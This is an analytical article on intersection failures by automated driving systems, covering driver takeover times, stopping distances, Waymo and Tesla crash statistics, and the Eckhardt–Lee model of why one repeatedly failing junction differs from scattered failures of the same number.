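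Many experiments give participants much more help than this. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology did a memory task while the car drove. The car alerted them to take over when they were about seven seconds from a collision, and each person did this nine times. The experiment is relevant to systems that detect when the driver needs to take over, but much less so to a car that starts moving at a red light without alerting the driver.

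*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a research review, reports average driver reaction times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. One study covered 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, and the averages by manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster to urgent situations and more slowly when they were occupied with another task.

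The overall mean is only a rough guide to how quickly a Level 2 driver would react at a red light. Such a driver should already be watching the road, and so ought to respond faster than people in studies who were playing a game. But without an alert, the driver has to realise that the car is making a mistake, which may take longer than responding to a chime.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested silent failures directly. Twenty-four drivers, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook other vehicles on a simulated country road. The car stayed at 50 km/h and did part of the steering, while the drivers could only steer, not brake. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider, and would crash unless the driver intervened.

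In half of the automated trials, driver and automation steered together throughout. In the other half, the automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel with enough force. When the car resisted their steering, drivers felt that it understood them less and that they had less control. At a junction, a driver who has noticed an error still has to override the car, and resistance could delay the correction. Braking may be simpler than steering against resistance, though.

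The experiment is a poor guide to how often drivers would catch an error in ordinary use. George and colleagues told participants that the car might cause collisions and that they had to intervene. The drivers faced a dangerous failure in every automated trial, about once every 100 seconds, whereas an FSD owner may go weeks between serious errors and has no researchers watching. People who expect a failure and know they are being recorded are likely to stay more alert, so laboratory results probably overstate how well people supervise the software. The participants were also young and came from a university community. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

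### The distance covered before a driver brakes

The earlier example of a car setting off on red left out the distance the car needs to stop once the driver brakes. If the car accelerates at *a* metres per second squared for *t* seconds, it moves ½*at*² metres and reaches a speed of *at*. If it then brakes at *b* metres per second squared, it needs another (*at*)²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The total distance is ½*at*²(1 + *a*/*b*) metres.

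The table uses the same acceleration as before, 2, and hard braking of 8. Three of the times come from the review, and the two-second row is added for comparison.

| Time until the driver brakes | Distance covered by then | Distance covered once stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 s | 0.7 m | 0.9 m |
| 2.00 s | 4.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 2.72 s | 7.4 m | 9.2 m |
| 3.10 s | 9.6 m | 12.0 m |

If the nearest lane of cross traffic begins 5 metres beyond the stop line, the driver has two seconds to start braking. A driver who takes the review's average of 2.72 seconds will stop more than 4 metres too far forward, probably in the path of crossing cars. A car that pulls away quickly leaves even less time. In Li and colleagues' measurements, InterFuser covered its first 5 metres from rest in 1.8 seconds.

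The distance grows with the square of the time, so even a short warning helps. If the car showed its intention one second before moving, the driver who needs 2.72 seconds would brake after 1.72 seconds of movement and stop after 3.7 metres, short of the cross traffic. NHTSA's question about timely warnings in its FSD investigation matters for this reason. Such displays have some experimental support. *From Awareness to Intent* cites a study in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures.

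### Drivers who know a bad junction

A driver who has seen the car run a particular red light might get the same one-second advantage without a warning by holding a foot over the brake on the next visit. Such drivers plausibly intervene sooner than drivers new to the intersection, but neither Delft experiment tests this. Both varied the order or position of the events to limit learning, which is sensible when comparing control methods or warning times but removes the local knowledge a regular commuter would have.

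Local knowledge could also make a driver slower to react. Someone whose car has stopped correctly at a junction 50 times has good reason to relax there, and may be less ready for a failure that depends on the exact position of other traffic, as MILE's did. The owner who reported a red-light error in January 2026 said the car had first stopped as it normally did.

A simulator experiment could measure both effects. One group would see the car fail at a junction, another would see it stop correctly there many times, and a third would have never seen the junction before. The car would then start moving on a red light for all three groups, and the researchers would compare how far it travelled before each driver stopped it. The researchers would have to hide the failure among many uneventful drives so that participants did not expect it.

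## Crash statistics for whole fleets at intersections

A fleet's crash statistics cover whatever its cars meet in ordinary driving, rather than situations chosen by researchers as in tests. These statistics provide the strongest evidence that software can be safer than people at intersections. Nearly all of that evidence comes from Waymo, because most companies with driverless cars don't publish how many miles their cars drive.

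### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table shows two types of collision between vehicles.

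| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, with any injury | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Intersection, with an airbag deployed | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Front-to-rear, with any injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Front-to-rear, with an airbag deployed | 57 | 34 | −41% |

The 15 injury crashes at intersections amount to 0.055 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. Because there were so few crashes, the rate is uncertain. The standard Poisson model for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.031 to 0.091. Even the top of that range is 94% below the human rate.

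Waymo derives the human benchmark from police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. It doesn't adjust the airbag figures this way, which probably favours the human drivers.

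*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison. It covered 56.7 million miles and was published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo reports that this study also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, so the result has held while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. The researchers were Waymo employees, but outsiders can check the current counts because Waymo lists the federal report number of every crash it includes.

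Some crashes at junctions fall outside the intersection category. If a Waymo hesitates at a green light and the car behind hits it, the crash counts as front-to-rear, a category that accounts for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Independent analyses

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first had to make the two sets of crashes comparable, because companies were required until 2025 to report incidents as small as a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of their crashes. The researchers read the descriptions in the federal reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

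That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, random variation would put the true reduction between about 60% and 76%. That range doesn't account for doubtful decisions about which crashes to keep.

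IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little by then. Waymo's own figures for Austin, now based on 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes, though this is a different measure.

Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Some Waymos may well be hit because they hesitate, but not enough to make rear-end crashes more common overall than they are for human drivers.

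IIHS's published results do not report intersection crashes separately. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) comes closer by comparing each crash type's share of all crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Turn-across-path crashes, in which one vehicle turns in front of another coming the opposite way, had a share among driverless crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share among human ones, depending on how Jang filtered the reports. For example, if a fleet has a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers, and its share of turn-across-path crashes is half the human share, it has a sixth as many turn-across-path crashes per mile.

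Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and the federal data offer no direct way to check its accuracy on turn-across-path crashes. The model would have to miss more than half of these crashes to explain the whole difference between the driverless and human shares. Jang also tried counting every left-turn or U-turn collision with another motor vehicle as a turn-across-path crash. The driverless share was still lower in most comparisons, but it was higher than the human share after Jang reweighted the human data to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate. The finding of a lower driverless share is therefore probable but not certain.

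An older study that Jang discusses seems to contradict this finding. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that automated vehicles had 1.98 times the odds of an accident when turning. They combined driverless and driver-assistance systems, included all kinds of turn, and matched accidents by conditions instead of comparing the mix of accidents. Both results could be right, since a system might, for instance, be bad at tight right turns but still rarely turn left in front of oncoming traffic.

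Jang also found that in collisions between vehicles going straight across each other's paths, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. Some of the driverless cars may have braked in time to soften the crash, and others may have stopped in the way, as Waymos have done at dead signals. Jang's figures don't show how many did each.

All these analyses depend partly on crash descriptions written by the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues also used the descriptions, so their classifications may somewhat favor the companies.

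### Is the average driver the right benchmark?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that this makes the standard far too low. In an earlier edition of its safety data, Waymo replied that comparing its cars with everyone on the road shows how they change safety today. It added that nobody knows how many miles alert, sober drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

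Waymo's comparison with average drivers suits a city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis, though it can't show that the cars drive as well as a careful person. But even if careful drivers had injury crashes at intersections at only a quarter of the average rate, they would have had 101 over Waymo's mileage, nearly seven times Waymo's 15.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The analysis found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the latest human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, and 92% fewer than for all human-driven cars. The two reductions are similar, so better equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

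Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, since nobody was on board to be hurt for nearly half of Waymo's miles in the IIHS study. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Doubling Waymo's injury crashes at intersections to 30 to allow for this would still leave them 93% below the benchmark. The airbag comparison depends much less on who is inside, and its result is almost the same.

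Other mismatches are harder to quantify. Electrek reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it. The benchmark rate is also per mile rather than per junction, so a company could lower its rate by routing cars around difficult left turns. These problems make the exact percentage doubtful, but none seems large enough to explain a 96% difference.

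### What Tesla counts

Tesla publishes a different kind of fleet figure for FSD, the average distance between major collisions. The table shows this distance as Tesla reported it in February 2026. The FSD figure comes from Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions* and the others from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

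| Group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD, North America | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 |
| All US drivers | 660,000 |

Teslas using FSD have 88% fewer major collisions per mile than US drivers overall, and 58% fewer than manually driven Teslas with active safety. The 88% figure also reflects the car's automatic braking and any difference between Tesla owners and other drivers. Tesla's advertised "85% less crashes", which Senator Markey's office questioned in a letter to NHTSA, is close to the 88% figure.

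According to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, Tesla bases its definitions on federal regulations, and a major collision involves airbags. Tesla can identify such a collision directly from its cars' data. The US average relies on government data and estimates of unreported crashes, and Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could raise or lower it.

The type of road also matters, because motorways have few junctions and fewer crashes per mile, and only a little over 3 billion of FSD's 8.2 billion miles were in cities. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, rightly argues that Tesla's categories may compare motorways with rural main roads, and that its drivers, vehicles and locations also differ from the benchmark. His estimate that this could distort the comparison by a factor of 5.7 is unreliable, because it combines a ratio of collisions with a ratio of deaths.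 Rural roads can have fewer collisions but more deaths, because people drive faster on them.

A later Tesla analysis partly answers this objection by separating road types. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety, over about 3 billion kilometres in North America in 2025. EVwire reports that major collisions were 68.8% lower with FSD on arterial roads, 49.6% lower on urban roads and 40.3% lower on local streets. This is Tesla's best evidence on the kinds of road where most intersections are. But owners choose when to use FSD, and if they switch it off before a junction they distrust and then crash there, the crash counts against manual driving.

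Tesla's European results include too few collisions to be conclusive. EVwire (2026) reports that FSD had no collisions in 26 million motorway miles between April and July 2026, compared with about nine expected for manually driven Teslas with active safety. FSD had six collisions on other roads, but a fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from about two to 13 over the same distance could have had six by chance.

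No public figure gives FSD's crash rate at intersections. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined federal reports of crashes in which the other road user was moving and someone alleged an injury. It found that 34.8% of these crashes occurred at intersections, more than on any other type of road. This figure is a share of crashes, not a crash rate, and it combines driverless cars with Level 2 systems.

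### Software and driver in one number

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure FSD and its driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers prevent a crash in all but one of 500 cases, so there is one crash every 5 million miles. Software that errs ten times as often, every 1,000 miles, would have the same crash rate if its drivers failed to prevent a crash in only one of 5,000 cases.

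The combined rate is still useful to someone deciding whether to buy FSD and supervise it properly. But they can't use it to predict how often they will have to intervene, or how the car would behave without them.

Tesla's robotaxis might eventually help separate the two. Fortune (2026) reported that by Tesla's own benchmark they crashed four times as often as human drivers. But this rate was based on few crashes, including one at 2 mph, and the service had started with a person in the car. By late July 2026, Tesla had covered only about 380,000 miles without supervision, according to Electrek. An average driver would have less than one major collision in that distance, so even a record with no major collisions would prove little.

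### A safe fleet with one bad junction

Like the overall pass rate in Tesla's fixed-route tests, a very low crash rate can hide repeated failure at one place. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year, and human drivers would have 150 injury crashes at intersections over the same distance. The fleet has eight such crashes at ordinary junctions. It also passes one awkward junction 3,000 times and runs the red light there 1,000 times. If one in 500 of those violations injures someone, that adds two crashes, for a total of ten.

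The fleet has ten crashes in total, 93% fewer than the human benchmark, even though its cars run the light at the awkward junction on one pass in three. If human drivers have one injury crash per 3 million passes there, the fleet's risk is 2,000 times theirs.

The averages hide such a junction because they leave out most of what happens there:

- Violations without a crash do not count, though they made up most of the incidents NHTSA cited when it opened its investigation of FSD's traffic violations.
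- Blocked traffic does not count either. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its own moving or stopped car, to match the police data. If a stalled Waymo makes two other cars collide with each other, the crash is absent from its comparison.
- A driver who brakes in time removes the error from FSD's crash record.
- The number of passes at each junction is missing too.

### Are injuries what matters most?

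Waymo argues that safety research should focus on crashes that cause injuries, because minor damage is quick to repair. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, the association of state highway safety officials, says that the public has expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

This is a strong argument against taking Waymo's cars off the road for making recognisable mistakes. Waymo estimates that they have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In the invented fleet, avoiding 140 injury crashes elsewhere far outweighs the two at the bad junction, if the only choice is between accepting both effects and giving up both. But the company can usually fix the problem at the junction without losing the benefits elsewhere.

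Injury figures are also slow to reveal the fault. The hypothetical fleet runs the red light almost three times a day but injures someone there only about once every six months. A person with a camera could discover the problem in an afternoon, long before it changed the fleet's crash rate. For FSD, injury figures may take even longer to reveal such a junction, because drivers who use it regularly can learn to brake there.

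## Why identical errors differ from the same number of scattered errors

Two fleets can have the same average failure rate and still endanger people in different ways. In an invented example, two fleets each drive through 10,000 junctions, with 100 passes a day at every junction. Cars in fleet A fail on 1 pass in 100,000 at every junction, while cars in fleet B fail on 1 pass in 10 at a single junction and never elsewhere. A failure here is a wrong manoeuvre, such as entering on a red light, whether or not it causes a crash.

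Each fleet makes a million passes a day and averages ten failures. The fleets are hard to tell apart from daily totals alone, because even the day-to-day variation is similar. The differences appear when failures are counted separately for each junction.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the daily total | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day at the worst junction | 0.1% | 99.997% |
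| Chance that two successive cars both fail at a randomly chosen junction | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the next car at the same junction fails, after one has failed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

At fleet B's bad junction, the chance that all 100 cars get through without a failure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In fleet A, all junctions are equally good, and each has a failure about once every 1,000 days.

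### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

Let θ be the chance that a car fails at a particular junction. For fleet A, θ is 1 in 100,000 at every junction. For fleet B, it is 1 in 10 at one junction and zero at the other 9,999. The average over all 10,000 junctions, written E[θ], is 1 in 100,000 for both fleets.

If each car fails at a junction with probability θ, independently of the other cars, the chance that two in a row both fail there is θ². For a randomly chosen junction, the chance is the average of θ² over all junctions, E[θ²].

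The variance of θ measures how much junctions differ. It is the average squared distance from the mean *m* = E[θ], so Var(θ) = E[(θ − *m*)²]. Multiplying out the square gives E[θ²] − 2*m*E[θ] + *m*², which simplifies to E[θ²] − *m*². Rearranged, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

For fleet A, the variance is zero, so the chance of two failures in a row is the square of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. For fleet B, the squared average is the same, but the variance is 0.0000009999, and adding the two gives 1 in a million. Direct calculation gives the same result, because a random choice lands on the bad junction 1 time in 10,000, and two cars both fail there 1 time in 100.

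Dividing E[θ²] by E[θ] gives the table's last row, the chance of a second failure after a first. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write it as the average failure chance plus the ratio of the variance to that average. If the average stays the same, a higher variance makes a second failure more likely after a first without changing the expected total number of failures.

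### Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs

The formula comes from work on software reliability. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams each write a program for the same task and using the majority output. If the programs failed independently, most of them would almost never be wrong at the same time.

In a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee examined whether separately written programs fail independently. They defined θ for each input as the fraction of programs that would fail on it, out of all those programmers might write. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies, and two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never met. The failures would be independent only if θ were the same for every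 input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses, but they do so in 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. The extra percentage point is the variance in the probability of tails across the two conditions.

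When failures are rare, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of having them vote. In one hypothetical case, almost 99% of inputs caused no failures in any program, and the average chance of failure was 2 in 10,000. A vote among five programs cut that chance about a hundredfold, but the calculation that assumed independence gave a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold.

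Cars in one fleet don't fit this model because they all run the same program. Eckhardt and Lee mention an extreme case in which every version has the same faults, so having several versions brings no benefit. A fleet running one release is an example of this. If two cars received exactly the same input, and the software had no random variation, either both would fail or neither would.

The fleets' θ therefore has a different meaning from Eckhardt and Lee's, which is the share of programs that fail on a given input. A junction presents a huge number of inputs, with different traffic, light and weather. B's 1 in 10 is the share of those inputs on which its one program fails.

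Successive cars are also less independent than the calculation assumed. Suppose B's cars fail only when low sun shines on the signal, and that this accounts for the 10% of passes that go wrong. Consecutive cars then tend to fail together, and the chance that two cars in a row fail at a random junction rises from 1 in a million to nearly 1 in 100,000.

Cars also don't vote, so one that reads the signal correctly can't overrule the one ahead that has misread it. Mixing different programs in a fleet would therefore spread failures out without necessarily preventing any. If ten programs each ran a tenth of the cars, and each had its own bad junction where it failed 1 time in 10, there would still be ten failures a day, but only one at each bad junction. In practice, some junctions would probably be hard for several of the programs, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave.

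### When the driver has the same weakness

A Level 2 car has a backup decision-maker, the supervising driver. Safety engineers call such a backup *redundancy*. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that redundancy helps less when the same factor, called a common cause, affects both the main system and its backup. For example, low sun can dazzle both the driver and the camera, and a badly placed signal can mislead both.

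Suppose two fleets each make ten software errors a day, fleet A at scattered junctions and fleet B all at one junction. If drivers fail to correct 1 error in 100 on average, fleet A has one uncorrected error every ten days. If fleet B's junction is so confusing that drivers there miss 1 error in 10, it has one every day. But if drivers can easily see what confuses the software and miss only 1 error in 1,000, fleet B has one every 100 days.

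Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods. The chance that two such programs both fail is the product of their average failure chances plus a covariance, which is positive if the same situations are hard for both and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. A Level 2 system would benefit greatly from a negative covariance. No public data show whether the covariance is positive or negative for FSD and its drivers at unusual intersections.

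### What random road testing misses

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that accumulating miles on the road amounts to random testing. Each mile samples the situations that occur in ordinary driving. If the software fails on a random pass with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *t* passes is (1 − *q*)*ᵗ*.

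In both invented fleets, *q* is 1 in 100,000, so a test of 100,000 random passes finds one failure on average. About 37% of such tests still find none, and cutting that to 5% takes about 300,000 passes. A single failure also doesn't show whether the company has fleet A or fleet B. A tester has to return to the same junction to find out.

Visiting every junction the same number of times brings almost no gain. With 100,000 passes, each junction gets ten, and fleet B still gets through all ten at its bad junction without a failure 35% of the time. The comparison changes if the bad junction is quieter or busier than the rest.

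| Daily passes at the bad junction | Chance that 100,000 random passes miss the error | Chance that ten passes at every junction miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 35% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 35% |

This matches Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that neither approach is always better. Planned tests are better at finding flaws in rare situations, while random driving is better for common ones.

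Planned tests help much more if the tester can guess where to look. Testing 100 odd-looking junctions 30 times each takes only 3,000 passes, and if B's bad junction is on the list, the chance of missing the error is 4%. Simulations provide some evidence that such guesses can work. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that predicts risky moments and concentrates tests around them. Across two driving programs, its tests had a failure rate 129% higher than that of random tests.

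Finding more failures in tests does not always make a fleet safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of such faults could prevent less harm than fixing one that causes a failure every week.

### After a warning, and after an update

Suppose a resident reports a failure at a junction to each company. For fleet A, the report is little help in predicting failures at that junction, where the next one is about 1,000 days away on average. In fleet B, another ten cars will fail there the next day. If fleet B's company takes 30 days to respond, there will be about 300 more failures, all in front of the same homes, schools and shops.

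People who live near B's junction can't avoid the danger by choosing which car they ride in, since most of them are pedestrians, neighbours and other drivers. Someone who crosses the junction on foot every morning is exposed to the error hundreds of times a year, but would never be exposed to it in another part of B's city.

An update can also bring a new error to every car at once. Suppose a new release for fleet A misreads one kind of arrow signal on 1 pass in 100, and 500 junctions have that signal. Failures jump by 500 a day. A million human drivers could not all pick up the same bad habit overnight. Tesla's rolling stop reached its early testers through a single update, although it was a deliberate function.

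A larger fleet doesn't reduce this risk. If fleet A doubled in size, the typical daily variation in its independent failures would fall from 32% to 22%. But if a release has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, the chance that every car receives that fault is 1%, whether the fleet has 2,000 cars or 2 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar result for financial AI agents that share one model. It recommends dividing a fleet into segments and using different models to limit how far a fault spreads, but it shows that some shared risk can remain even when every agent runs a different model.

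A company can get much of the benefit of segments by releasing an update gradually. If only 1 car in 100 received the faulty release at first, the release would cause five extra failures a day instead of 500, though the company would still have to notice them among the usual ten.

### Easier to find, reproduce and remove

Concentration has the advantage of making errors easier to find and study. A camera at B's junction would soon record a failure, as at the bad junction in the crash-rate example, while a camera at any one of A's junctions might run for years without recording one. Engineers could drive through B's junction 20 times and expect two failures to study.

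Chance can produce small clusters too. In fleet A, two failures at the same junction on the same day happen by chance about once every 200 days, but three happen only about once in 1,600 years. The same number of failures is weaker evidence against chance when it is spread over a longer period. Over a full year, about 60 of A's 10,000 junctions would have three or more failures by chance. This is one reason NHTSA's case at Joppa would be easier to judge if the agency had published the dates.

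Once engineers can reproduce an error, they can vary the conditions until they find what triggers it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) mentions a diagnostic tool that does this in simulation by re-running a scenario with altered software and physical settings. It also cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, in which failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix changed only one file.

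A single repair can remove far more failures than anyone has observed. Popov and Littlewood explain that one fault usually affects many inputs, and that removing it makes the software handle all of them correctly. The company can then send the repaired version to every car. The repair is also quick to check because, as with the Jacksonville left turn, 29 passes without a failure would be good evidence that B's cars no longer failed 1 time in 10. The same check for fleet A would take about 300,000 passes.

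Fleet A might be just as easy to repair if all its failures had one cause. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a flaw confined to one kind of situation from a flaw, such as a perception error, that can appear in many. If A's cars fail whenever a reflection on the signal has a certain shape, the errors are scattered across the city but identical in kind, and one software change could remove them all. If A instead has 10,000 small flaws, one at each junction, repairing one prevents only one failure every 1,000 days.

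### Human drivers have bad junctions too

Human errors also cluster. Kemper County Messenger's *The deadliest intersections in America* counts 894 US intersections that each had at least three fatal crashes between 2004 and 2021, 2,940 in total. In Vancouver, *Pedestrian injury and the built environment* identified 32 hot spots, 21 of them at intersections, among 2,358 collisions between vehicles and pedestrians over six years.

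Some places get onto such lists through bad luck, as some of A's junctions would. *Pedestrian crash causation analysis near bus stops* (2024) names this as a problem in ranking places by their crashes. A site chosen after an unusually bad period will probably have fewer crashes afterwards even if nobody changes anything, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Researchers correct for chance variation in crash counts by combining a site's own record with the average for similar sites. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives the example of a mile of rural road that had 12 crashes in a year, when four would be expected from similar roads. The standard method weights the expected figure at 56% and the observed figure at 44%, and estimates the road's true rate at 7.5 crashes a year. That is still worse than similar roads, but by much less than the raw count suggests.

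*Bayesian Node Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá* (2026) found that crash counts varied between places more than a simple chance model predicts. Intersections where four or more road segments met had substantially more crashes, though the study does not show that the layout caused them. *The Dilemma of Road Safety in the Eastern Province of Saudi Arabia* attributes hot spots either to poor road geometry or to driver mistakes caused by too much information. Driving software struggles at unusual intersections for similar reasons.

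People also keep making errors after a warning. Streetsblog SF's *See it the deadliest intersections in the United States* (2022) describes two intersections that had a combined 16 fatal crashes, all after a 2005 plan identified both as dangerous.

Still, errors are less concentrated at a hot spot for human drivers than at B's junction, because a confusing layout misleads only some drivers, and those who pass every day can learn from a near miss. Nobody can change all the drivers at once. The road authority can alter the junction, but it often learns of a problem only through injuries. Methods based on crash records start only after crashes have happened, according to PIARC's *Crash-Based Identification (‘Reactive’ Approaches)*, a road safety manual. A company with recordings from its cars could act on errors that hurt nobody.

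### Does only the total harm count?

Suppose one failure in 500 injures someone, wherever it happens. Each fleet then injures about seven people a year. Fleet A's injuries are scattered, so any given junction would have one about every 1,400 years, while all of fleet B's occur at the same junction.

Real failures in different places may not be equally harmful. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, modelled cars that sometimes overlooked a hazard. At high speed, the same chance of overlooking one did more harm on the open road than at intersections, and at low speed the reverse was true. But even if the harm were equal, the two invented fleets would probably not be equally acceptable.

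Someone who counts only total harm would say that a fleet that causes seven injuries at one junction is as bad as a fleet that causes seven injuries in seven different places. Before anyone knows which junction is the dangerous one, every resident faces the same average risk from either fleet. The industry's case for deployment also rests on totals. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, reports that some proponents see a moral imperative to deploy the technology because it saves lives. He replies that less net harm is only a starting point.

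One reason to agree with him is that B's company can foresee the harm. After a few failures at the junction, it knows where the next ones will happen, and it can avoid all ten a day by rerouting 100 of its million daily passes. A's company also expects about ten failures tomorrow, but it doesn't know where, so it can't warn anybody or reroute its cars. A motorist who ran the same red light every tenth morning after being told about it could not excuse this by pointing to a perfect record everywhere else.

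Identical errors also differ in fairness, because residents near B's junction bear all of the fleet's injuries but receive no more of its benefits than anyone else. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a net reduction in risk does not make up for shifting risk onto vulnerable people or for negligent driving by the computer. They want a company to meet each of these requirements separately. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman described them as constraints to satisfy before optimising anything else.

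American practice is partly consistent with this view. Koopman (2024) observes in a slide presentation that recalls are based on patterns of losses, not just on the combination of probability and severity used in classical risk assessment. This doesn't prove that regulators are right to act on patterns. But a pattern is also good evidence of a repairable defect, and even someone who cares only about totals should welcome such evidence.

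In most cases, then, both views recommend removing the error. They conflict only if removing it causes more harm elsewhere than it prevents. If a new release fixed the error at B's junction but caused 11 scattered failures a day, there would be less than one extra injury a year, and many people would accept that to stop exposing the same residents to a known danger. If it caused 100 scattered failures a day, about 73 people a year would be injured instead of seven. Fairness to the residents could hardly justify that, because the people injured elsewhere have a claim to safety too.

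The residents' complaint also depends on how dangerous the junction was with human drivers. If they used to injure 20 people a year there, B's cars have made it safer, and the residents can object only that the company has left a repairable error in place. If human drivers injured one person there every ten years, B's cars have made the junction more dangerous, and the residents bear that harm while the rest of the city benefits.

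## How an error is reported and corrected, and why it can recur

A company may leave a repairable error in place knowingly, or because it never learns of the error. To stop FSD from going straight out of the right-turn lane in Iron Mountain, Michigan, Tesla would first need a recording of the error. It would then have to pick that recording from many others, find the cause, change the map or the software, test the change and release it. Finally, somebody would have to check that cars no longer go straight from that lane.

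Tesla has described parts of this path in public, mainly through examples that turned out well. Outsiders have to infer the rest.

### From an intervention to a recording

When a driver intervenes, the company has a clear moment to examine. If the road is empty and the driver lets the car go straight, there is no sudden braking or steering, and the error may look like a normal crossing. Drivers who know the junction may also switch FSD off before they reach it, which protects them but leaves the company without evidence that the software still fails there.

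Interventions are ambiguous too. A driver may brake because the car is in the wrong lane, because a passenger feels sick, or because there is a free parking space. The company needs the video and the car's planned path to tell these reasons apart.

Elluswamy's example of the pedestrian with a dog shows that Tesla receives at least some recordings of interventions, but it almost certainly can't examine everything. If the 1.3 million cars that get its driving software each drove half an hour a day, they would produce 650,000 hours of driving daily. Watching that at normal speed would take about 27,000 people working around the clock. Software presumably chooses most of the clips, and a poor connection or the owner's privacy choices may also prevent a clip from reaching Tesla.

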